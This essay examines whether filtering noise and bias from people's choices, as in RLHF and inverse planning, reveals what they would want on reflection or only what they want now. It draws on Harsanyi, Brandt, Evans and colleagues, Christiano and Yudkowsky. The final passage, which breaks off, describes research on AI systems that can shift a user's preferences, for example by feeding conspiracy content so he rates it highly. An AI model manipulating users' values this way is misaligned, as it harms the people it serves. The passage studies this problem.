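# Does correcting for human error reveal what people would want on reflection, or only what they want now?

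## What de-noised and idealized preferences are

Economists, philosophers and AI developers all try to infer what people want from what they choose. But people misread menus, pick whatever is listed first and believe false things about what they are getting. Anyone who learns from their choices therefore has good reason to model these errors and filter them out, though it is less obvious what is left afterwards.

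In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers should correct for behavioural effects in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers usually assume that each person has definite, consistent preferences and reports them with some random error, but behavioural effects also influence people's answers. Conitzer and colleagues mention research on kidney allocation, where people can become indecisive when their answers have moral implications. Correcting for such an effect seems to require a model in which it hides a person's "true" values, so they ask, "But do these 'true' values correspond to anything real in the world?" They also worry that the correction might throw away valuable information and that someone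 might use it to get rid of inconvenient feedback. They leave all of these issues open.

"True values" can mean more than one thing. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) assume that people hold true preferences which bias can obscure, and they try to learn what a person would express without the bias. They also describe the unbiased answer as one that a person might reach by deliberate reasoning instead of rules of thumb. Their main illustration is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and both removing the bias and reasoning deliberately would lead to the same correct answer.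 But logic can't check the answers to many other questions, such as what to eat tonight or how blunt a chatbot should be, and there the two descriptions can pick out different answers.

### Four senses of what a person wants

An *actual preference* is what a person favours given her present values and beliefs, whether or not a particular choice expresses it. Someone who wants the soup but points at the wrong line of the menu still prefers the soup. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, uses the term more broadly for whatever a person's behaviour and statements indicate, which would make the pointing mistake part of the preference. The narrower sense allows for choices that misrepresent what a person prefers.

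A *de-noised preference* is an estimate of a person's actual preference, with slips and biases in her choices filtered out. Someone else usually makes this estimate from a record of her choices and an *error model*, a description of how her choices depart from her preferences. If the error model is wrong, the estimate will probably be wrong too. Economists have a related practice, which its critics call preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, a critique of the practice, describes it as an attempt to reconstruct the preferences that people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. The phrase "reasoned correctly" is as loose as "true values", since it could mean just reading the menu properly or thinking a good deal about what is worth eating.

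An *informed preference* is what a person would prefer if her values stayed the same and her relevant factual beliefs were true. Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly thinks medicine B is, so he prefers B. His informed preference is for A, because he wants to get well and is mistaken only about how. Ron need not be careless or inconsistent to make this mistake. If he asks for B every time, filtering random slips out of his requests won't reveal his informed preference.

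An *idealized preference* is what a person would favour after reflection under specified good conditions. This reflection may change her values as well as her beliefs. The conditions differ from author to author, and *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) quotes two well-known versions. Sunstein and Thaler describe the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Harsanyi describes those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

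*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea's history in moral philosophy back to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if a person who is fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being. Philosophers who endorsed or developed similar accounts include Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton. They start with the person as she is and imagine giving her full information about the world and about what living through each option would be like. What she would then want, or some part of it, determines what is good for her.

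These authors do not all draw the distinction in the same way. Fumagalli separates informed from ideal preferences largely by degree. Ideal preferences must be fully informed and consistent, while informed preferences rest on accurate information and considered judgment but may be incomplete and partly inconsistent. That distinction is useful in welfare economics, where nobody has full information. But it does not depend on whether a person's values have changed, since someone could in principle learn every relevant fact and still care about exactly what she cared about before.

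### Noise, bias, false belief and value change

A choice can differ from the one a person would make on reflection for at least four reasons.

*Noise* is random variation in choices that favours no option systematically. A diner who is equally hungry and sees the same menu on both days might order one dish on Monday and another on Tuesday. With enough choices, this variation averages out. *Bias* is a systematic influence on choice that the modeller counts as error, and it does not average out. If every menu lists the chicken first and people tend to pick the first item, a thousand more orders will show the same tendency. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI training: aggregation can deal with random noise but not with the structured errors that framing and context produce.

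What qualifies as bias under this definition depends on what the modeller counts as error. Probability theory settles the Linda problem, and few people would defend ordering a dish because of where it appears on a page. Other cases are harder. Horter and colleagues include in their discussion of bias the finding that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same size. A modeller can treat that as a distortion and remove it. But perhaps the person simply minds losing things, and the modeller has removed part of what she cares about. The record of her choices doesn't show which it was.

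*False belief* is different again, because a person can reason well from it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists inaccurate and incomplete information, along with irrationality, among the things that sway decisions. It also cites a method by Gong and Zhang that infers a person's reward function together with her beliefs about how her surroundings behave. A *reward function* scores outcomes numerically to represent what a person wants, and developers can train an AI system to maximize it. Someone who knew that Ron believed medicine B would work could correctly read his request as a wish to recover.

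*Value change* is a change in what a person cares about, rather than in her beliefs or in how well she acts on her values. Reflection can cause it, and so can age, friendship or advertising.

The borders between these are not always sharp. Sobel imagines a man who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it. If he already wants pleasant tastes and doesn't know that pineapple is one, tasting it corrects a belief. If the first mouthful gives him an entirely new liking, it looks more like a change in what he cares about. Harsanyi describes a drug addict who decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug and seeks medical help, but still gives in when the urge comes. Harsanyi counts the wish to stop as the man's real preference. The man's drug-taking is neither random nor ignorant, and a statistician who only averaged his behaviour would conclude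 that he wants to carry on. To conclude that he wants to stop, she would have to decide in advance that giving in to an urge is a kind of error.

### The standard choice model

Researchers who infer preferences from choices usually start from one formula. For a choice between two options, A and B, it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when she can have either A or B. Her scores for the two options are u(A) and u(B), so the gap between them, u(A) − u(B), is positive if she scores A higher. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The *rationality parameter*, β, measures how reliably she picks the option she scores higher.

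If the gap is zero, the formula gives A a 50% probability whatever the value of β. As the gap grows in A's favour, that probability climbs towards 100%, steeply at first and then more slowly. A person will therefore often pick against a slight preference but rarely against a strong one. β sets how fast the probability climbs. When β is zero, she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her probability of picking the higher-scoring option approaches 100%. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's usual name, Boltzmann rationality, which comes from a distribution in statistical mechanics. Researchers who leave β out of the formula are in effect setting it to 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Researchers cannot infer β from choices alone, because doubling β and halving every gap leaves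 all the probabilities unchanged.

In RLHF, people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs. Developers fit a reward function to the comparisons by choosing the scores that make people's judgments most probable under the formula, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies using this curve by starting from satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Suppose a modeller knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available score on average. Many patterns of choice would fit that fact. The formula gives the pattern with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds the fewest further assumptions about the person, and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of β. This is a respectable argument if the modeller knows nothing else, but it gives less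 support if the modeller also knows, for instance, that the person's errors lean towards the first item on the list.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related criticism, that models of noisy choice leave out people's systematic departures from the best option, such as framing effects and loss aversion. Changing the noise model does not help much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model in which the person follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. This allows for lapses of attention, but the lapses still don't favor any particular option. To handle a bias, the error model must include a term for that specific bias.

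### A choice of dinner

The four senses of preference can give different results for one person, as an invented example shows. A diner often eats at a restaurant that serves chicken and lentils. By her present values and beliefs, she scores chicken 1 point above lentils, and her β is 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so she orders chicken on about 73 evenings in 100 and lentils on the other 27.

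Suppose a system learns from these orders and then orders for her. It recovers the 1-point gap, treats the 27 lentil dinners as noise, and always orders chicken. If her actual preference is what counts, this is an improvement, because she gets the dish she favours every night instead of most nights.

A bias would make her preference harder to learn without changing the result. Suppose the menu lists chicken first, and this adds half a point to its pull. She would then order chicken about 82% of the time. A modeller who allowed only for noise would estimate the gap at 1.5 points, and one who also allowed for the menu's order would recover the original gap of 1 point, but both would send her chicken.

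She thinks the birds lived outdoors, but they spent their lives in a crowded shed. Because she already cares a little about how animals live, correcting this belief narrows the gap to 0.4. Her informed preference is still for chicken, but it is weaker.

Then she reflects. She learns no new facts about the shed, but she thinks about what it is like to live in one, talks it over with a friend, and comes to care more about the birds. The gap is now −0.8, so her idealized preference is for lentils.

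| | Chicken's lead over lentils | How often she would order chicken with β = 1 | The dish she favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preference | 1 | 73% | Chicken |
| Informed preference | 0.4 | 60% | Chicken |
| Idealized preference | −0.8 | 31% | Lentils |

If the error model is right, the de-noised preference matches the first row, and the system that acts on it orders chicken every time. On reflection, though, the diner would want lentils. By that standard, the correction is worse than no correction, because she ate lentils on 27 evenings in 100 when choosing for herself, and the corrected system never orders them.

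Reflection could instead have widened the gap to 2 points, if the diner had decided that she was worrying needlessly and might as well enjoy her food. Removing the noise would then have brought the system closer to her idealized preference as well as her actual one. How often reflection confirms or overturns people's preferences is an empirical question. The example also assumes that one option already led by 1 point before she saw a menu, and that reflection would lead her to one particular result.

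People hold roughly three views on this question. Some think that removing error approximates reflection, because reflection is mostly correcting mistakes. Others think it only measures present preferences better, and that what a person would come to value on reflection is a separate matter. Still others think there is often no prior preference to recover, because many answers express either no preference at all or a *constructed preference*, which the person forms while answering and which depends partly on how the question is asked. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this about many of the value-laden judgments used to train AI.

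## The view that removing error approximates reflection

On this view, a person already cares about certain things but makes mistakes that keep her from choosing accordingly, and reflecting well removes those mistakes. Someone who modelled her mistakes accurately could therefore work out roughly what she would conclude without waiting for her to reflect. The view draws support from three well-known accounts of good reflection, which all define it largely by what goes wrong in ordinary choice.

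### Reflection as the absence of defects

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions strong enough to hinder rational choice. Her true preferences are the ones she would have without these defects, if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

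Harsanyi has a moral reason for defining true preferences this way. He holds that a person's own wants are the only ultimate test of what is good for her, but he also accepts that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. He reconciles these claims by saying that such a want conflicts with what the person herself prefers at some deeper level, so correcting it requires no outside standard. Sadism, envy and malice might survive this correction as true preferences, so he excludes them by a separate rule when he adds up what is good for society.

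The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a similar test in their book *Nudge*, which *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* quotes. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. One of their examples is choosing among many prescription drug plans. Their critics accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, for example, rival suppliers sell the same product at different prices, and customers often miss the cheapest tariff because the pricing is complicated. It is hard to imagine a customer defending such a choice on reflection.

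Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, asks what would happen to a person's desires under what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt rules out praise, blame, rewards, punishments, induced relaxation and the influence of anyone's prestige, because any of them could introduce someone else's values. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt applies the test to intrinsic desires, which are desires for things the person wants for their own sake.

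Loeb (1995) summarizes Brandt's procedure as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Loeb also quotes Peter Railton, who says a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". Like Brandt, Railton describes the reflective person partly by the absence of mistakes, including mistakes in choosing means to his ends.

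| Defect in ordinary choice | Harsanyi's remedy | Thaler and Sunstein's remedy | Brandt's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or missing beliefs | All relevant facts | Complete information | Relevant available information |
| Inattention | The greatest possible care | Full attention | Vivid and repeated attention to the facts |
| Poor calculation | The greatest possible care | Unlimited cognitive abilities | Logic |
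| Weak self-control | A state of mind suited to rational choice | Complete self-control | None |

### When the two targets coincide

Suppose a person's choices depend on her values, v, and on the four things in the table: her beliefs, attention, calculation and self-control. Let e stand for these four, and e\* for their ideal condition. A modeller estimates v from the choices she makes with her ordinary e, then calculates what someone with those values would choose under e\*. When she reflects, she also moves from e to e\*, but her values may change from v to v′. If they do, her reflective choice follows from v′ and e\*, whereas the modeller's calculation still uses v.

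Correcting for error gives the same result as reflection if reflection changes only a person's beliefs, attention, calculation and self-control, and the error model covers all four correctly. The results might also agree by chance, for instance if the person's values change too little to reverse their ranking of the options, but agreement is guaranteed only if both conditions hold.

Correcting for false beliefs takes more than filtering, because the modeller has to replace a person's false beliefs with true ones and may have false beliefs of his own. Harsanyi concedes in a note that an observer can only ask what someone would prefer if her beliefs were correct by the best information the observer has. Two observers with different information can therefore reach different answers about the same person.

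Economists have tried to correct particular errors in this way. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes a method by Kőszegi and Rabin, who start from the bets a person accepts. They assume that he prefers more money to less and a higher chance of a better outcome, and from this they infer how likely he thinks each outcome is. If his estimates do not match the actual frequencies, they recalculate what he would have chosen with correct ones. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They fit a model of how people actually choose, which includes a tendency to misjudge probabilities and an extra dislike of losses. Then they set both to the values implied by the standard theory of rational choice under risk and use the corrected model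 to choose the treatment. This is a reasonable way to help a patient who cannot answer, as long as his extra dislike of losses really was an error.

In the dinner example, correcting what the diner believed about the shed reduced chicken's lead over lentils from 1 point to 0.4. On reflection, she also came to care more about the birds, which put lentils ahead by 0.8. If reflection had only corrected her belief, her idealized preference would have been the same as her informed preference, and a system that ordered chicken for her every night would have given her what she would want on reflection.

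A defender of the view can dispute that description. Suppose chicken's lead is 1 − w × h, where h is how badly she thinks the birds lived and w is how much each unit of h matters to her. While she thinks they lived outdoors, h is 0 and the lead is 1. When she hears about the shed, h rises to 1. If w is 0.6, the lead falls to 0.4. Reflection brings the lead down to −0.8 only if w × h reaches 1.8. This could happen because w triples, so that she cares three times as much as before. It could also happen with w still at 0.6 if h rises to 3, because she had known about the shed without grasping how bad it was to live there. In that case she has corrected a belief, and removing error would lead her to lentils.

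The defender's description may well be the better one for some diners, but it does not help a modeller who has only the diner's past orders. She placed all of them while she took h to be 0, so they contain no information about w, or about how bad she would judge the shed to be if she thought about it properly. Harsanyi suggests estimating what someone would prefer with better information either by analysing her other preferences or by looking at what knowledgeable people prefer. For example, the diner might already pay extra for eggs from hens kept outdoors. Her friends who have visited such sheds might have stopped eating chicken, though that is weaker evidence, since they may have cared more about animals to begin with.

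### How to infer errors and preferences together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how to infer a person's preferences and systematic errors together from the same choices. Others had already inferred the preferences of agents with false beliefs. Evans and colleagues added time inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them. They mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

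They model time inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting. An outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how steeply the value falls. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow counts for only $55 today, so a person choosing between that and $100 now takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days counts for about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days for about $3.44, so she prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

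Evans and colleagues apply this to people walking through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but she passes close to the farther donut branch and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had wanted the café, she would have kept walking. Her route makes sense if she set out for the café without expecting to be tempted. Evans and colleagues call such an agent Naive, because it wrongly assumes that its future self will weigh the options as it does now. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, meaning that she correctly predicts the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut store.

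The inference works backwards from the route to the person:

1. Evans and colleagues write a program that plans a route for an agent with given preferences, beliefs, steepness of discounting and type (Naive, Sophisticated or not discounting at all). The agent's choices also contain noise, which follows the same kind of formula as the standard choice model, with a parameter that plays the role of β.
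2. They define a large set of possible agents that combine these features in different ways. Before seeing a route, they treat every value of each feature within a fixed range as equally likely.
3. For each possible agent, they calculate how probable the observed route would be.
4. They use Bayes' rule to turn these figures into a probability for each agent, given the route.
5. To find out what the person prefers, they add up the probabilities of all the agents with that preference, whatever their beliefs and biases.

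Alice's walk implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café to donuts, because she set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts. Beth's walk has another possible explanation if her beliefs are unknown. She may have been walking to the noodle shop, not knowing it was closed, and then settled for the café.

One result comes from three trips by one person, who ends up at the donut store twice and at the café once. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, because on the café trip they took the long way round, as Beth did. A modeller who assumed only noise would conclude that the person prefers donuts and that the café trip was a mistake.

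They then tested whether people make similar judgments. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, knowing that the walker had accurate beliefs. Each participant then rated four explanations of either Alice's walk or Beth's. The highest-rated explanation for Alice was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth that she avoided it. The set-up favoured these answers, since participants had little reason to suspect ignorance or a taste for donuts.

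A second experiment removed those hints and asked people to write their own explanations, 31 of them for a version of Alice's walk and 40 for a version of Beth's. The model's three leading explanations matched the participants' in each case. This time, false beliefs and ordinary preferences did better than temptation. Evans and colleagues point out that temptation can explain these walks only if the scores for the café and the donuts fall within a narrow range.

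In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and judged which place the walker preferred. Of these, 54% chose the café, give or take 7 percentage points, and Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59. The match is loose, because the margin includes an even split and because the share of people who give an answer is different from one observer's confidence in it. Still, if people had only counted visits, most would have said donuts.

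These experiments support the claim that people use errors to explain each other's choices. They cannot test whether the walker would choose the café on reflection, because the walker is only a figure on a grid. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a standard other than what human judges infer. Their model also covers only some of the errors that the view would remove. It represents false beliefs and weak self-control, but it treats inattention and poor calculation as random noise, except for the Naive agent's mistake about its own future choices. It treats discounting as an error because Evans and colleagues defined preferences without it, an assumption that is easy to defend for someone like the regretful smoker.

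### Desires that reflection removes or creates

Brandt's procedure causes more trouble for the view, although it seems to support it. Suppose a man dislikes dogs because one bit him when he was five. He knows that most dogs are harmless, he avoids them consistently, and he isn't giving in to any urge, so an error model would have nothing to correct. But if he repeatedly and vividly reminded himself how different other dogs are from the one that bit him, his dislike might fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational. The reminders would have changed what he likes without correcting any of his beliefs.

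The same treatment may also weaken many harmless or even admirable desires. People pick up a taste for Christmas carols partly by association with presents and holidays, and some might lose it if they dwelt on this for long enough. Brandt's answer, which *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes, is that a desire is irrational only so far as repeated reflection would actually diminish it. The book objects that this is no real restriction, because what reflection "would actually" do is still hypothetical. That seems too strong, because what would happen to a desire can differ from what could conceivably happen to it, just as what would happen to a glass if someone dropped it can differ from what could conceivably happen. But hardly anyone has gone through the treatment, so a modeller following Brandt would have to predict its effects, and a record of choices is a poor basis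 for doing so.

The treatment can also leave in place desires that most people would call defects. Brandt accepts that a desire counts as rational if the person learned it so firmly at an early age that no amount of information would remove it. Sennett objects that the craving of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and family would then count as rational. Harsanyi similarly asks why the outcome of a psychological procedure should overrule an addict's own judgment that he would be better off without the drug. Evans and colleagues could filter out the craving as a temptation, but they would keep the dislike of dogs that Brandt would filter out.

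Brandt also counts a desire as rational if the treatment would produce it. A filter can't do that, since it only takes things away.

Someone could rescue the view by adding failures of imagination to the list of defects. Rosati (1995) quotes an early version of the ideal from Henry Sidgwick, in which a person not only foresees the consequences of each course of action but has them "adequately realized in imagination". Murphy (1999) quotes another passage, in which Sidgwick asks for a forecast that is emotionally as well as intellectually perfect. By this standard, the diner who had never pictured life in the shed was making an error. Harsanyi's "state of mind most conducive to rational choice" is even more open to interpretation, since it could describe a person who is calm or one who has just visited the shed and is upset.

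If the list of errors is long enough, a theorist can attribute any change that reflection causes to some earlier defect, such as coldness, narrowness or lack of imagination. Reflection then removes only error by definition, and "error correction" means the same thing as idealization. But the modeller cannot use this list, because he has to know what the person would conclude on reflection before he can say which errors to correct.

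Harsanyi has a subtler way of keeping a person's preferences fixed. The philosopher James Griffin had raised the case of someone who does not like caviar now but would love it after training his palate. Harsanyi replies that training does not change this person's informed preferences, which favour eating caviar with a trained palate but not with an untrained one. The diner's preferences can be described the same way. She prefers chicken if she cares a little about the birds and lentils if she cares a lot, and reflection changes neither preference. But nobody can use these preferences to decide what to order for her tonight unless she also has a preference about which of these two people to be.

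### Means and ends

The defender's best reply is that such cases are unusual. When people's choices differ from what they would choose on reflection, the difference usually concerns means rather than ends. The customer on the wrong energy tariff can switch without reconsidering what she wants money for. Harsanyi's patient Ron wants to recover and has only picked the wrong medicine. This reply fits the account of a person's good given by John Rawls, whom Rosati also quotes. On that account, a person's good is the plan he would choose, after careful reflection on the facts, as the one that would best realize "his more fundamental desires". Rawls judges the plan by those desires, as people do in most ordinary planning.

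In a harder example from Harsanyi, Peter could become a good mathematician or a good historian, and he chooses history. An observer might rightly think this a mistake if Peter has misjudged his abilities, his job prospects or how long his interest in history will last. But Harsanyi argues that it would be out of place to tell Peter he is wrong because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter has no desire to choose his career by that standard. So even a decision this large can go wrong mainly through false beliefs. Harsanyi also thinks that people's basic desires are much the same, including desires for health, security, friendship, knowledge and worthwhile accomplishments. If he is right, people rarely need to find new goals through reflection.

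This reply makes the view plausible for many purchases, treatments and career plans. But nobody in this debate has counted how many disagreements are of each kind, and Harsanyi's own account contains two reasons to expect exceptions. One is that people with the same basic desires can rank them differently, so one person may put work before family while another does the reverse. The diner already wanted a good dinner and cared about animals before she thought about the shed. On reflection, she could reverse her choice by giving one of these ends more weight, without acquiring a new end or correcting a fact.

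Means can also turn into ends. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who learns mathematics for its usefulness and comes to love it. He also describes people who let making money crowd out activities they would otherwise value more, and says they act against their own informed preferences. Suppose someone began saving to feel secure and now enjoys watching the balance grow. Showing her that she already has enough to be secure would correct her belief about the means, but it might not change her wish to save. She could reply to Harsanyi that she has all the facts and still wants the money.

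## The view that removing error only measures present preferences better

The saver who has all the facts and still wants more money may feel differently in ten years. According to the second view, correcting the errors in her past choices cannot show whether she will, so finding out would take separate evidence. People who hold this view can disagree about whether reflection improves a person's values. They claim only that an estimate of her present values is not an estimate of her later ones.

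### What the estimate converges on

Modellers usually fit the standard choice model by maximum likelihood, which means that they pick the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a diner has ordered chicken m times and lentils n times. If chicken's lead over lentils is g, and P(g) is the probability that she orders chicken at that lead, the probability of her record is

P(g)^m × (1 − P(g))^n

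The estimate is the value of g that makes this largest. If the model is right, the estimate converges on the lead that generated the orders as the number of orders grows.

In the dinner example, that lead was 1 point. If the modeller knows that β is 1, an estimate from 100 orders will fall between about 0.56 and 1.44 about 95% of the time. With 10,000 orders, the range shrinks to 0.96–1.04. On reflection the diner would favour lentils by 0.8, but more data does not move the estimate towards −0.8, because the formula uses only her orders, all of which she placed before she reflected.

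A better error model doesn't help with this. When the menu lists chicken first, correcting for menu position lowers the estimate from 1.5 points to 1, as long as the modeller has also seen what she orders when lentils are listed first. That estimate correctly measures her present preference, and there is no further error to remove. A modeller could still reach −0.8 by assuming that, even with a neutral menu, some bias adds 1.8 points to chicken's pull. But he would then be treating her whole liking for chicken as a mistake, and nothing in her orders would support that.

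If her values change partway through the record, the estimate may match neither set. Suppose half the orders come from before she reflected, when she chose chicken 73% of the time, and half from afterwards, when she chose it 31% of the time. Overall, she ordered chicken on about 52% of evenings. A model with one fixed lead treats her change of mind as noise. It estimates the lead at 0.08, which implies that she hardly minds which dish she gets, although she had a clear favourite both before and after reflecting. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the related worry that, when AI systems learn from moral judgments, researchers may mistake one session's answers for a stable preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point about personalized assistants, which aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer and so miss later changes in the user.

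Someone who holds the first view can accept all of this and still go on to calculate what the diner would choose if the diner's defects were removed. That calculation is correct whenever reflection leaves the diner's values unchanged, so the convergence argument doesn't refute the view. But if reflection does change those values, the modeller can't detect the mistake from the data, and more orders would only increase the modeller's confidence in the wrong answer.

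### What a complete record would contain

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that working out what a person wants would be hard even with complete data about her behaviour. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table that lists what she would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano calls this problem easy because real modellers have far less to go on, but he thinks it is far from solved.

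But the table also includes her mistakes, so a system that reproduced it perfectly would do no better than she does. To do better, it needs a model of her mistakes, which specifies which parts of her behaviour to discard and which to keep. Christiano writes that this error model "isn't an afterthought". Researchers can't choose it by predictive accuracy, as they normally would, because a model can predict a mistake without labelling it as one. Other researchers later proved this point formally. Christiano allows that a simple error model may be good enough for a narrow task such as driving, but he doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

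This only partly supports the second view. "Any sequence of observations" includes very long ones, so one row of the table gives the diner's order after a month of reading about poultry farming, visiting sheds and arguing with friends. If that month counts as good reflection, the table already includes the choice she would make on reflection. But other rows give her order after a month with a charming poultry farmer, after a month of advertisements and after three nights without sleep. Somebody has to decide which of these experiences count as reflection, because the table doesn't include that information.

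The problem also affects the second view. Somebody has to decide which of the choices the diner would make tonight are mistakes, so a modeller with the whole table could not simply read her present preference from it. The convergence argument yields the right lead only if the error model is right, and he can't check that from the table.

Nobody has the whole table, which does favour the second view. Modellers have only a few of its rows, mostly from ordinary evenings when the diner wasn't reflecting much, and removing errors from those rows doesn't supply the missing ones. Even the whole table would leave out some idealized conditions, because it covers only what she would do with the brain she has.

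### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes an ideal that goes well beyond the table. He proposes that a very powerful AI system should aim at roughly what humanity would want under better conditions, wherever people's wishes under those conditions would agree. He states the conditions in four clauses, which can also apply to a single person. An error model could help much more with meeting some of these conditions than others.

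The first condition is that people "knew more". Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows where the diamond is and that Fred wants it can work out that he would ask for B. Error correction can supply this much if it replaces false beliefs as well as filtering choices, and the result is Fred's informed preference. But Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI system to look like. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expects that different versions of Fred's future would produce different programs. A list of corrected facts can't replace those years of education, because the years would also form some of the values that Fred brings to the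 question.

The clause "thought faster" is easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would see and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. A computer could do that week of planning for her. It would need the information that she wants the banana without too much bother, but it would hardly need a model of her errors. However, Yudkowsky extends the clause to include thinking with more neurons, and he accepts that she might find the resulting wishes harder to understand. At that point, it is unclear whether only her planning has improved.

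His third condition is that people "were more the people we wished we were". Fred says he has decided to kill Steve because Steve hurts others, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve would not help Fred. An error model could partly support this conclusion by classifying the plan as a mistake, since it conflicts with a principle Fred already holds. Harsanyi sided with the addict's wish to stop for a similar reason. But the modeller would have to know Fred's principle and his real motive, which Yudkowsky discovers by imagining a look inside Fred's mind. Yudkowsky also relies on a prediction about how Fred's values will develop, namely that his wish to be free of hatred will grow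 stronger over the years.

Error correction cannot meet the last condition, that people "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky's forecast has to include the people someone would meet and how they would change one another, because he does not want to know what she would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. An error model is more likely to treat other people's influence as a distortion, and Brandt kept praise, blame and prestige out of his procedure for that reason. Yudkowsky wants to include some social influence because it can make people nicer, but he expects that some, such as the pull of trashy television, would not be worth including.

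Yudkowsky also proposes a measure that applies across the four clauses. He calls it distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain to someone what her improved self would want. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, as Fred would about the box. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve here. At a long distance, she would find what her improved self wanted incomprehensible. Most corrections of error are at a short distance. The diner would agree at once that she hadn't meant to choose by position on the page, but she might need the month of reading before lentils seemed the obvious choice. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should normally stop when the friend would no longer readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere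 for each other's good.

### When an AI system can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model changing preferences mathematically. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes an action at each step and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. In the standard model, one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change that state as well as the world.

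Developers then have to decide which scores to add up. One option, real-time reward, scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step. Another, initial reward, scores every step by the state she started in.

What a person wants now and what they would want on reflection differ in the case of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy content at 100.

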